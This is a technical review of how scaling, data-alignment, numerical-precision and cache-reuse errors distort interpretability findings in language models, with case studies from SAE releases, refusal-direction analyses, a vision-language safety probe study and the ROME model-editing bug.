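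A 49% error can occur here without a bug, because the code does what the method prescribes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes a related approximation when it calculates how attention heads respond to SAE latents from the weights alone. It normalizes each latent's direction separately, whereas the model normalizes the whole residual stream. The paper repeated the analysis without normalization on 128 heads of Gemma 2 9B, and its main findings held. This is somewhat reassuring, but both versions could be wrong in the same way because neither uses the divisor the model would compute on real text.

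### The scale a sparse autoencoder expects

Activation vectors can be hundreds of times longer in one layer than in another, which makes SAEs awkward to train. The training loss for the Gemma Scope SAEs adds a penalty for active latents to the squared reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

If the activations were ten times longer, the squared error would be 100 times larger and the same $\lambda$ would have a hundredth of its relative weight. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided all activations from a given layer by one constant $C$, chosen to make the average squared length 1, which let them use the same settings everywhere.

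Skipping normalization when using a finished SAE can make a latent appear active when it should be off. A latent in these SAEs is active only if its score exceeds a threshold learned on scaled activations. Suppose activations are divided by $C = 10$, the threshold is 1 and all biases are zero. An activation that scores 8 before scaling scores 0.8 after it, so the latent stays off. If the script skips this division, the score is 8 and the latent appears to fire strongly.

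One solution is to fold the constant into the SAE after training. Lieberum and colleagues multiplied the thresholds by $C$ and adjusted the biases:

$$\theta' = C\,\theta, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ stays the same, and users pass in raw activations. But a user who has read that training used scaled inputs might scale the activations too, which turns off latents that should be on.

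| What the script does | Threshold | Raw score 8 | Raw score 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales the input, constant not folded | 1 | 0.8, off | 1.5, on |
| Uses raw input, constant folded | 10 | 8, off | 15, on |
| Forgets the scaling | 1 | 8, **on** | 15, on |
| Scales the input although the constant is folded | 10 | 0.8, off | 1.5, **off** |

The number of active latents will often reveal this error, but not in a TopK SAE, which always keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents. The count stays the same even if the wrong latents are kept, which can happen because the biases stay the same size while the rest of each score grows tenfold. Cosine similarity can fail to reveal a related mistake. If the script scales the input correctly but doesn't multiply the reconstruction by 10, the result may have a cosine similarity of 1 with the original vector, while the squared error is 81% of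 the vector's squared length.

There is no standard scale. Lieberum and colleagues mention that Anthropic's researchers scale to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, which for Gemma 2 2B makes the inputs roughly 48 times longer than Gemma Scope's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adjusts for a mean and standard deviation and folds both into the weights after training. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) first subtracts a learned bias, then subtracts each vector's own mean and divides by its own length. Because the mean and length differ for every vector, they can't be folded into the weights, and the user must repeat the whole procedure each time.

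Scale also affects steering. A latent's direction $D$ and strength $z$ satisfy $Dz = (cD)(z/c)$ for any nonzero constant $c$, so the strength is meaningful only relative to the direction's length. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that setting a latent to 1 in two SAEs may not produce equal interventions, and recommends recording how strengths translate into activation units. For example, with directions of length 1 and a normalization constant of 100, a strength of 5 moves the residual stream by 500 in an unfolded SAE but by 5 in a folded one. A researcher comparing the two could wrongly conclude that one SAE has much better latents for steering.

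### Cases in SAE libraries and releases

SAELens lets users choose how to normalize activations before training. Some of the example configurations in its guide turn normalization on, and others don't mention it. The guide warns that Anthropic's settings assume normalized inputs, so copying only the sparsity penalty from them could produce a very different SAE. One SAE design in the library stops adding latents when the remaining error falls below a threshold, and that threshold doesn't adjust to the size of the input. According to SAELens, a suitable threshold might be 10 or even 50, depending on the model and layer.

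The library itself used to make the scale easy to lose. According to a copy of its changelog on Safety CLI, a site that tracks Python packages, change 229 made the trainer fold its estimated scaling factor into the SAE when training finished. Checkpoints saved during training did not include the factor until the later change 395, so a user who loaded an unfinished SAE had the right weights but no record of the scale. Change 395 also removed the stored factor after folding, presumably so that nobody would apply it twice. Neither entry names a published result affected by the missing factor.

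A documented mismatch in a release turned out to have a different cause. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, ShayanShamsi asked why a Gemma Scope SAE activated more latents than the average of 68 per token given in its file name. Counting only latents with activations above 1, ShayanShamsi found between 56 and 155 per token after the first token, with a mean of 105. The first token, whose vector is abnormally long, activated 5,245 of roughly 16,000 latents.

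A member of Google's organization on Hugging Face replied that this was expected. The SAE was trained on the base model, but ShayanShamsi was running the instruction-tuned one, whose larger activations push more latents over their thresholds. When Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations to the base model's average size, fewer latents were active, but the SAEs' trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse, so rescaling isn't much of a remedy. The count in the file name is still worth checking, because ShayanShamsi used it to notice that something was different.

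### Contributions that added up to three times the total

The best-described errors of scale are in Reblitz-Richardson's calibration note. The three cases below all come from that one research programme, and nobody outside it has replicated them. The note demonstrates each failure on only one or two models. The cases show how such errors happen but are weak evidence of how common they are.

The OLMo-3 ratio of 3.05 came from an attempt to find which attention heads and MLPs write the refusal signal into the residual stream. Most models normalize the input of each block, so the block's raw output goes into the stream. OLMo-3 normalizes the output instead:

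$$h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)) \quad \text{in Llama and Qwen}, \qquad h + \text{Norm}(\text{Attention}(h)) \quad \text{in OLMo-3}$$

The analysis had added up the raw outputs and skipped the norm. To include it, write $o_k$ for the output of head $k$. At any one token, the norm multiplies the total by a fixed set of numbers $g$, so it can be shared out among the heads:

$$\text{Norm}\Big(\sum_k o_k\Big) = \sum_k g \odot o_k, \qquad g = \frac{\gamma}{\text{rms}\big(\sum_k o_k\big)}$$

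With this correction, and the same one for the MLPs, the ratio became 0.9999. The fraction assigned to the MLPs also rose from 0.23 to 0.384, so dividing every contribution by 3.05 would not have worked. Papers often rescale contributions to total 100%, which here would have hidden the only visible symptom and left the proportions wrong.

The original check set only a lower limit, and its replacement requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. The new check would still miss errors that cancel, such as head contributions that are too large and MLP contributions that are too small. A ratio near 1 also doesn't make the contributions causal, because removing a head would change the divisor in $g$, a problem Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier papers had not used this decomposition, so the error didn't affect them.

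### When every random direction looks like a match

Researchers often ask whether a direction, such as the one for refusal, lies within the span of other directions, such as those for moral content. They measure the fraction of it that does, from 0 to 1. They can then compare this fraction with those for random directions that have the same variances and correlations as real activations. A fraction higher than 95% of the random ones counts as evidence of a match.

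On Qwen, that 95% mark was 0.92, so even a direction lying 90% within the moral set would have looked like chance. Llama's mark was 0.36. In a related test of the cosine similarity between pairs of random directions, the marks were 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama. Reblitz-Richardson gives 0.26 for OLMo-3.

A few very large entries in Qwen's and Llama's activations cause this. They dominate the random directions, just as massive activations dominate the first token's vector, so most of these directions line up regardless of their other entries. The large entries also make real directions look alike. In Qwen, directions for ethics and for moral content had a cosine similarity of 0.90.

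The participation ratio shows how severe this was. It estimates how many independent directions the activations effectively vary in, from the variances $\lambda_i$ along their principal directions:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and near 1 when one variance dominates. It was 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo-3. After each entry was divided by its standard deviation, with attention sinks left out of the calculation, the ratios rose to 39, 89 and 94. OLMo-3 was the control because its activations had no dominant entry, so the rescaling should not have changed the conclusion for that model, and it didn't.

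However, rescaling did not settle Reblitz-Richardson's original question. The refusal direction scored 0.20 on the rescaled activations, compared with 0.10 for the control directions. A second remedy, removing every entry that carried more than 5% of the variance, gave 0.21 for refusal but 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Refusal therefore looks unusually close to the moral directions under the first remedy and unusually far from them under the second, so stopping after either one would have given a clear and possibly wrong answer. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the measurement needs a different prompt format or token position, and acknowledges that rescaling can also flatten a real signal.

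### A published layer effect that was mostly scale

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) proposes a measure for probes that are already close to perfect. The measure, called critical noise, is the level of random noise added to the activations at which the probe's accuracy collapses. A more robust representation should tolerate more noise. In OLMo-2 1B, after 36,000 training steps, the critical noise was 1.8 in early layers, 6.5 in middle layers and 10.0 in late layers.

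The experiment added noise in the same raw units at every layer, but activations are larger in late layers. Noise of size 2 overwhelms a layer whose entries are about 2 but barely affects one whose entries are about 10. A fairer measure divides the critical noise by the root mean square of the layer's activations. This reduced the ratio between late and early layers from between 7 and 15 to about 2, and the order of the layers did not hold at 8 of 37 checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim the remaining factor of 2 as a real effect, because equalizing the size of the activations doesn't equalize how their variance is spread.

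The paper's limitations section warned that differences between layers might partly reflect activation size, and named the control that would test this but had not yet been run. The paper justified using raw units by stating that every comparison stayed within one layer and checkpoint, but its layer result compared different layers.

Reblitz-Richardson caught the error after publication by rereading the programme's list of claims in a fresh context, without the history of the earlier working sessions. The rereading led to an erratum. Reblitz-Richardson declines to credit the programme's written calibration rules, which had not flagged the error.

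Even the account of the correction has two discrepancies. It gives late and early values of 10.0 and 1.8 as an example of the 7- to 15-fold range, but their ratio is 5.6. No value in the published table exceeds 10.0, which suggests that the test stopped there and the true ratio was larger. The account also describes late layers as more fragile, but the paper's results had shown them to be more robust.

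The erratum withdrew a second finding, that representations grew more fragile late in training. Raw critical noise had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7, but the rescaled value stayed roughly flat (13.8 to 15.0). The revised abstract recommends rescaled noise for comparisons between layers and raw noise for comparisons within one. Comparisons within a layer still need some care, because its activations can also change size during training. The paper's comparison of three fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 depends on raw noise. Their probes were about equally accurate, at 74% to 75%, and differed only in raw critical noise, at 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94.

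## Do saved activations still match the samples and layers they are labelled with?

Running a large model takes far more compute than training a probe, so researchers usually save activations once and reuse the file in later analyses. The file is mostly a block of numbers, and either a vector's position in the block or a separate list of labels identifies its sample and layer. A program will accept any pairing of vectors and labels whose sizes match.

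The supplement to *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a November 2026 study, gives an unusually frank account of how saved activations can stop matching their labels. The study tested whether vision-language models, which receive an image and a text request together, represent dangers that depend on both. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photo shows fresh food but unsafe if it shows spoiled food. The team saved activations from four layers each of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

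### Right numbers in the wrong rows

The problem first appeared when two extraction programs saved different activations for the same samples. These models turn an image into tokens, which normally come before the request. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the request can't affect the activations at the image tokens, and both programs should have saved the same vectors there. Instead, some values differed by up to 370, although the cosine similarity stayed above 0.99. A few huge entries shared by all the vectors could explain the high similarity.

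One program put the vectors in the wrong order. It processed the samples in chunks. For each chunk, it added all the first-layer vectors to a list, then all the second-layer vectors, and so on. After the last chunk, it reshaped the whole list as if every sample's first-layer vector came before any second-layer vector.

Suppose samples A and B form one chunk and C and D form the next, and write A1 for sample A's vector at layer 1. With two layers, the list is A1, B1, A2, B2, C1, D1, C2, D2. Cutting it into two rows of four gives:

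| Label | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Sample D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A1 | B1 | **A2** | **B2** |
| Layer 2 | **C1** | **D1** | C2 | D2 |

Four of the eight vectors are now under the wrong sample and the wrong layer. The misplaced share grows with the number of chunks. With four layers and 100 equal chunks, only 4 of the 400 blocks of vectors end up in the right place. These always include the first and last blocks, so spot-checking the beginning and end of the file won't reveal the error. A probe trained on the file would mostly be given other samples' vectors, and a researcher could mistake its poor accuracy for evidence that the layer holds no information.

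The team first considered three other explanations. One was that the request was reaching the image tokens. To check this, the team compared runs with a placeholder request to runs with another sample's request. The image-token vectors agreed to within 0.004, so the wording made no real difference. Another explanation was an indexing error. The team rejected it because the row with the matching label was the closest match for at most 1% of samples. But misplaced rows would produce this result, and they turned out to be the cause.

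The third possible cause the team tested was batching. It ran each of 64 samples alone, with its neighbours in the file, with samples from the same request group, and with a random partner, and got bit-for-bit identical vectors each time. After ruling this out, the team ran both programs in one process, where their outputs matched exactly. It then searched the saved file for one known vector and found it labelled with a different sample and layer.

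The fix was to reshape each chunk separately before joining them. The two programs then gave identical results for SmolVLM2. For Qwen3-VL, the median difference at the deepest layer fell from about 300 to 0.83 on MSSBench, one of the study's safety benchmarks. The team attributes the remaining difference to bf16 rounding. It is still 15% of the activations' standard deviation at that layer, which could matter to someone studying individual entries.

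### Testing the check on a scrambled file

The team now tests every file before analysing it. When the image comes first, samples with the same photo must have identical vectors at the image tokens. When the request comes first, different requests about the same photo must give different vectors. The program also runs the test on a scrambled copy of each file, which must fail. All 12 files passed, and all 12 scrambled copies failed.

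The scrambled copies were useful before the team used the test in any real analysis. One early version used a fixed threshold that a scrambled copy could satisfy, so the team replaced it. Another reported good files as corrupt because it applied the image-first rule to request-first files.

The test compares samples with each other, so it can't detect an error that affects them all the same way. If a program swapped layers 4 and 11 for every sample, vectors for the same photo would still match. The test also needs samples with a known relationship. A text-only study could include a few texts twice, far apart in the dataset, and check that their vectors match.

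A test must also be one that a probe can pass. The team removed the request and retrained the probes, expecting their AUROC to fall if the request had been useful. On the public benchmarks it barely fell, and often rose, so the team first concluded that the probes ignored the request. But the label in both benchmarks depended only on the image, so no probe could have passed. The team then assembled 198 photos, each with one harmless and one harmful request. On these, removing the request lowered the AUROC from between 0.87 and 0.96 to exactly 0.50.

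### Lists that no longer line up

Another bug affected the labels that assign samples to training, calibration and testing. Each comparison in the study consisted of one harmless and one harmful sample. The project stored the assignments in two lists, one with an entry per comparison and one with an entry per sample, which was twice as long. Several scripts used Python's zip function to match the comparisons with the longer list. This function pairs items in order and stops without an error when the shorter input runs out.

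For example, if four comparisons belong to training, testing, training and calibration, the longer list starts "training, training, testing, testing". The scripts then assign:

| Comparison | Correct assignment | Assignment after the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Training |
| 2 | Testing | Training |
| 3 | Training | Testing |
| 4 | Calibration | Testing |

Many assignments will be correct by chance. If 60% of samples are for training and 20% each for calibration and testing, two random assignments will put a sample in the same split 44% of the time. This may be one reason the numbers changed only modestly after the fix.

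The paper's central conclusion reversed, though. The study compared a low-compute probe on activations the model had already computed with a second run of the model under safety instructions. Before the fix, the probe appeared to perform better on every dataset. Afterwards, the second run caught 60.2% of harmful samples on one benchmark with Qwen, while the probe caught 51.6%. The team found the bug when a separately written version of the assignment code gave different results from the first, and it could trace the reversal because it had kept the old tables.

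Even correct assignments didn't keep the test data separate, because the team had split the data by request and 58.5% of MSSBench records shared a photo across the splits. Every photo in that benchmark has a fixed label, and a lookup table of file sizes in bytes could recover the labels perfectly. When the team kept each photo within one split, the Qwen probe's detection rate fell from 88.0% to 29.9%. The second run detected 55.8%, so the winner on that benchmark changed.

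Two of the project's programs also produced different test sets, although they appeared to use the same rule. Both assigned samples by a hash of the request, a number computed from its text, but only one normalized the text first, and changing a single character changes the hash. The first test set had 234 samples and the second had 238. The same kind of probe caught 103 of 117 harmful samples (88.0%) in the first and 100 of 119 (84.0%) in the second, with false-positive rates of 2.6% and 5.9%. Someone who saw only the detection rates might look for a cause in the model.

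A column's name can be wrong even when every row is in place. According to its caption, a column called "request" should have scored at chance on pairs with identical requests, but it scored between 0.83 and 0.96. The column held the activation at the last prompt token, which also attends to the image. The team also divided times measured at different batch sizes and concluded that the probe was 543 times faster than a second run. The correct figure for a batch of one is 409. The team withdrew a performance gap of 0.23 to 0.49 because it had subtracted an AUROC from a different measure of ranking.

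### A difference in prompt length that looked like a difference between models

The request cannot influence the image tokens in either SmolVLM2 or Qwen, because the image tokens come first in both. After the team fixed the row order, removing the request no longer changed SmolVLM2's image-token vectors, but it still changed Qwen's, by 0.0175 at the first of the four layers and 4.98 at the last. This looked like an architectural difference in whether the request affects the image tokens.

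The team suspected that the change in prompt length was moving the image-token vectors. Removing the request shortens the prompt and changes the shape of the arrays on the GPU, which can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. To test this, the team padded the shortened prompt to its original length with neutral filler. At Qwen's deepest layer, the filler moved the image-token vectors by 2.60, more than the 2.06 from removing the request.

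The saved data supported the same explanation. On MSSBench, samples that shared a photo but had requests of different lengths differed by up to 3.49 at the deepest layer. Once the team padded all versions of a prompt to a common length, the change was exactly zero in both models. The extraction program now stops if the lengths differ. None of the study's reported results changed, but without the filler test the team could easily have published a false difference between the two models.

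### Why a fresh run differs from the file

Researchers can check a file by recomputing some of its activations, but they have to expect small differences, some of which come from the number format. A bf16 number has 7 bits for its fraction, which allows 128 steps between consecutive powers of two. Between 256 and 512, each step is 2, so an activation of 300.7 rounds to 300. An error of 0.7 is small relative to 300 but may be larger than many other entries in the same vector. Converting the file back to fp32 doesn't recover the lost digits.

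Another 16-bit format, fp16, has steps of 0.25 in that range but can't represent numbers above 65,504. Khatri (2026) ran Gemma-3-4B in fp16 for *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, and the activations exceeded that limit, leaving undefined values in 80% of the stored arrays. The earliest layer's activations still looked normal, but those for generated tokens were meaningless too, because the model had chosen the tokens from undefined logits.

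The order of addition matters as well. In bf16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding each small number to the 1 separately gives exactly 1 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*). A GPU splits long sums into parts, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), the split depends partly on the size of the input. The activations for one text can therefore depend on how many other texts are in the batch.

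Setting a random seed doesn't help, because no randomness is involved. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes this from run-to-run variation, in which repeating the same batch gives different results, and finds that the usual source of that variation is uncommon in modern language models. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be repeatable and still disagree with each other. A library update that replaces one GPU routine with another could therefore shift the activations permanently. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to a common shape, which removes variation caused by batch size but not variation caused by a change of routine.

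Khatri measured how much batch size matters for probes, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations at the last prompt token by about 1% of their length in the two larger models and 0.5% in Gemma, and almost no vectors matched exactly. The vision-language team's perfect match across batches may therefore be specific to its hardware and software. In fp32, at least 99.9% of the Llama and Qwen vectors matched exactly.

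These shifts rarely changed a probe's classification. At the last prompt token, a different batch size in bf16 changed 0.14% of classifications. But by the twentieth generated token, two runs had produced different tokens for 25% of texts. Across all the batch size and precision changes Khatri tried, 12.9% of classifications at that token changed for texts whose tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. Anyone who saves activations from generated text should also save the token IDs, because a later check may otherwise compare activations from different sentences.

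Many of these changes don't show up in average accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because most changes cancelled out. Khatri's two probe tasks, film-review sentiment and spam, were fairly easy, and probes with more cases close to the decision boundary would probably change their verdicts more often.

Activation patching may be more sensitive to batch effects if it measures a change in probability. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times, varying the other prompts in the batch. Most token probabilities barely moved, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The softmax explains this, because with two candidate tokens, raising the gap between their logits by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but moves 0.99 to only about 0.991. A small patching effect on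 an uncertain answer could therefore be a batch effect.

Small numerical differences can grow over a long answer. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32. The contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers can change the accuracy a lot.

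Relative distance is more informative than cosine similarity for checking a file. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can differ by 14% of their length. When the vision-language team spread one model over several devices and compared the activations with those from a single device, the average relative difference was 0.5% and the largest was 2.6%. A 5% limit would have allowed all of these differences and still rejected two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

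### Files from before the fix

Fixing a program doesn't fix the files it has already written. Activations saved from Gemma 2 9B with the original, incorrect attention scalar of 224 are still wrong even if the researcher has since downloaded the corrected configuration, and their values still look plausible.

Noël describes a case where the corrected files existed but the analysis didn't use them. To compare SAEs, Noël had drawn a random sample from the list of latents active in all of them. Adding or removing one latent shifted the position of every latent after it. For example, picking the second and fourth entries from 3, 8, 12, 20, 31 gives latents 8 and 20. If latent 3 drops out, the same positions give 12 and 31. A rerun could therefore select almost entirely different latents even with the same random seed.

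Noël corrected the sampling and produced new files, but the script that calculated the paper's numbers kept reading the old ones. As a result, the paper compared two text collections of different sizes using samples that shared only 7 of 240 latents, and reported the difference as an effect of the amount of text. Noël regenerated the affected numbers and added a check that blocks comparisons between files that share less than 80% of their latents.

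The guard would have caught this error, but it allows up to 48 of the 240 latents to differ. It also can't detect an outdated file that has the right latents but the wrong values. Recording the code version and settings in each file would help with that. A checksum alone would not, because it detects only changes made after a file was saved, so the vision-language study's scrambled file would have passed.

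Noël's confidence intervals also silently depended on the order of calculations. They all used one random number generator, so adding an unrelated calculation earlier in the program changed every interval after it. Each interval now has its own seed.

### Reusing a key-value cache

Language models save some intermediate results as they generate text. For every token, each attention layer stores the token's key and its value, the information that later tokens receive from it. With this key-value (KV) cache, the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Researchers can also reuse one cache for many questions about the same image or document.

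The vision-language team reused a cache to speed up its second safety run and listed four ways this can give a plausible but wrong result. If the position count restarts after the cached tokens, the new tokens get the wrong rotary embeddings. If the new tokens can't attend to the cached ones, the model judges the text without the image. Some models add image information at several depths, and the run that reuses the cache has to do the same. Putting a safety instruction after the cached content also isn't the same as using a safety prompt that contains the content, so even working code may measure something the researcher didn't intend.

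A cache can also make an intervention appear to have no effect. If a researcher edits the residual stream at a token whose keys and values are already cached, later tokens will still use the old ones. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared text generation with and without a cache in fp16 on mathematics word problems. The texts diverged in every case. Copying the residual stream from the uncached run into the cached run removed a median of less than 1% of the divergence, and copying it at all layers at once increased the divergence on average.

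The differences between tokens disappeared in fp32, which supports rounding as the cause. Still, 100% is surprisingly high. In Khatri's fp16 runs, changing the batch size led to different tokens in only 3.6% of texts by the twentieth token. Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens, which gave small errors more chances to change the text. Switching off the cache may also alter the arithmetic more than changing the batch size does.

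Editing the text creates a different problem, because each token's stored vectors depend on all the text before it. *PatchKV* (2026) explains that after a change to an early passage, the keys and values of later tokens can be out of date even if those tokens haven't changed. Correcting their positions doesn't update their content. In an example from *ATTUNER* (2026), encoding the stored pieces at their correct positions raised the cosine similarity between their keys and those from a full run from 0.794 to 0.975, but didn't restore performance on the task.

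*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) discusses evidence that later cached states can retain information from a passage after the passage's own cache entries are removed. If a researcher masks a fact in the prompt and the model still answers correctly, the researcher may conclude that the model learned the fact in training, when it read the fact from the cache.

Reusing a cache after a model update can mislead a researcher who checks only one layer. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) tested such reuse on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At layer 37, using the old model's cache for that layer alone changed the output by a median of 0.019. Using the hidden state produced by earlier layers running on old caches changed it by 0.473, so most of the difference arose before layer 37.

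The risk is greatest when the study is about the update itself. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) moved caches between fine-tuned versions of a model and found that learned conventions and dispositions moved with them, while the capabilities it tested depended less on the cache. A researcher who reuses the base model's cache when looking for a fine-tuned behaviour may therefore remove the behaviour before measuring it.

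## Have mistaken findings been published and built upon?

An error spreads when later work cites, reuses or explains a result that the error produced. Running faulty code as the baseline for a new method also counts, because the faulty scores end up in another paper. A citation that corrects the result doesn't count. Most of the errors described so far probably didn't spread far, since the people who made them also corrected them, usually within a year. The best-documented exception is a mistake that remained in ROME's public code from 2022 to 2024.

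### What ROME should compute, and what its code computed

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) traced how GPT models recall facts and concluded that MLPs in the middle layers are decisive at the last token of the subject's name. If so, changing one of those MLPs should change the fact the model recalls, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) began as a test of that prediction.

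ROME changes a single weight matrix $W$, the second matrix in one MLP, and treats it as a lookup table. The vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token is the key $k$. The product $Wk$ is the value, which later layers turn into an answer. A subject's key depends on the words before it, so ROME puts several random prefixes in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys. Call this average $\bar{k}$, and let $v$ be a value that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

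$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - W\bar{k})\,\bar{k}^{T}C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^{T}C^{-1}\bar{k}}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys of other facts and helps limit damage to those facts. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $\bar{k}$ gives exactly $v$, as intended.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found that the published code did something else. In two places it used $k_u$, the key from the prompt without a prefix:

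$$\hat{W}_{\text{code}} = W + \frac{(v - W k_u)\,\bar{k}^{T}C^{-1}}{\bar{k}^{T}C^{-1}k_u}$$

Multiplying the faulty version's matrix by $k_u$ also gives exactly $v$, so the edit works on the plain prompt, which researchers use to check whether an edit succeeded.

The harm comes from the denominator. In the correct formula it is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive and is small only if the key is small. With two different keys it is more like a dot product, which can be close to zero even when both vectors are long. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and $\bar{k}$ is (3, 1), so that the correct denominator is 10. If $k_u$ is (1, −2.9), the code divides by 0.1 instead, which makes the change to $W$ 100 times too large. If an unrelated fact's key has a dot product of 2 with $\bar{k}$, the correct edit moves that fact's value by 0.2 times the intended change, but the faulty edit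 moves it by 20 times the intended change.

### Why subjects at the start of a prompt broke the model

For most facts the two keys are similar and the mix-up does little harm. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary edits with those that wrecked a model. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for harmful ones, while the numerator was only twice as large for the harmful ones. One harmful edit could raise the model's perplexity on a test text from 69 to 26,085. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the edited model was not far from guessing across its whole vocabulary. When $\bar{k}$ was used in every position, the highest perplexity after any of these edits was 71.

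Nearly all the harmful edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. The first token's activations are abnormal, as described in the section on tokens, and vary little from word to word. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys were on average 0.58 from their centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. Adding a prefix moves the subject to a later position and gives it an ordinary key, so $\bar{k}$ and $k_u$ are very different for these subjects.

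Yang and colleagues supported this explanation in two ways. When they put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the unprefixed keys became ordinary. They also tested the same facts on Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3, whose tokenizers add a BOS token, so the subject never comes first. These models were unharmed until the team removed the BOS token, and then collapsed. The cause of the abnormal keys is less certain. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J or Llama 2.

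Llama 2 7B also had 21 harmful edits of its own, out of 21,919 facts, all with subjects ending in a full stop. Yang and colleagues did not explain these. A likely cause is that the first full stop in a text also has massive activations in this model, as Sun and colleagues found. ROME's prefixes can contain full stops (such as "Therefore, I like."), so the subject's full stop may be the first one only when there is no prefix. This explanation still needs to be tested.

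### Five thousand edits with the corrected code

Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J, first separately, each on an unedited copy of the model, and then in sequence on one copy. They compared the original code with a corrected version that uses the averaged key throughout (r-ROME) and another that uses the unprefixed key throughout (p-ROME).

| Edits | Code | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in paraphrases | Unrelated facts kept | Combined score |
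|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% | 89.3 |
| Separate | r-ROME | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 92.2 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% | 91.4 |
| In sequence | Original | 62.4% | 59.1% | 52.1% | 57.5 |
| In sequence | r-ROME | 97.9% | 96.2% | 59.5% | 80.2 |
| In sequence | p-ROME | 99.9% | 94.1% | 52.6% | 75.6 |

When edits were made separately, the bug lowered GPT-J's score by about three points, and on GPT-2 XL the original code scored slightly higher than r-ROME (89.35 against 89.18). Anyone testing ROME this way had little reason to suspect the code. When edits were made in sequence, the original code did little better than chance. Each score is a percentage based on which of two answers the model finds more probable, so a model that had lost its knowledge would score around 50%.

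The bug was also harder to notice because the harmful facts were rare. Yang and colleagues' set for GPT-2 XL contained 77 of them, or about 1 in 285. So few failures barely change an average over separate edits. But when edits accumulate, one harmful fact is enough to ruin the model, and a random sequence of about 200 edits has an even chance of including one.

Repeated editing still damaged the model after the correction. When edits were applied in sequence, r-ROME preserved only 59.5% of unrelated facts, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model's general abilities still declined after many edits. The bug therefore explains the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline.

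Fixing the code also exposed a weakness that the bug had hidden. The original code had appeared to succeed on some facts only because it broke GPT-2 XL. On those facts, Yang and colleagues' corrected code installed the new answer only 5% of the time, because it fitted the edit to prefixed prompts and the test used plain ones. Adding a prefix during the test raised this to 100%, but success on paraphrases was still only 17%.

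### How a bug became a finding about model editing

At least three papers had reported the collapse before anyone traced it to the code. Gupta and two colleagues described it in January 2024 in *Model editing at scale leads to gradual and catastrophic forgetting*. Yang and others followed in February with *The butterfly effect of model editing*. According to its subtitle, a few edits can make a language model collapse. Both titles refer to model editing in general, but the collapse after a single ROME edit came from two misplaced variables in the code for that one method.

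The same month, Hu and colleagues attributed the damage to a mismatch between the edited fact and the edited layer, and built a new editor, WilKE, that chooses a layer for each fact. WilKE may still be useful, but a programming error caused part of the problem it was designed to solve.

Some of the people who diagnosed the bug had also reported the collapse. The symptom was hard to ignore, because an edited model would repeat one word over and over. Even so, Gupta and colleagues first looked for an explanation in ROME's mathematics, and turned to the code only when they found none. If the bug had lowered ROME's score by ten points instead of destroying the model, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

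The bug could also distort comparisons with other methods. A new editing method that scored 70 after 5,000 sequential edits would beat the original ROME code, which scores 57.5, but lose to r-ROME, which scores 80.2. Gupta and colleagues note that ROME is also widely used in interpretability research and in work on making models forget information. Neither group that diagnosed the bug reran those studies, so its effect on their conclusions is unknown.

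### Did later work adopt the fix?

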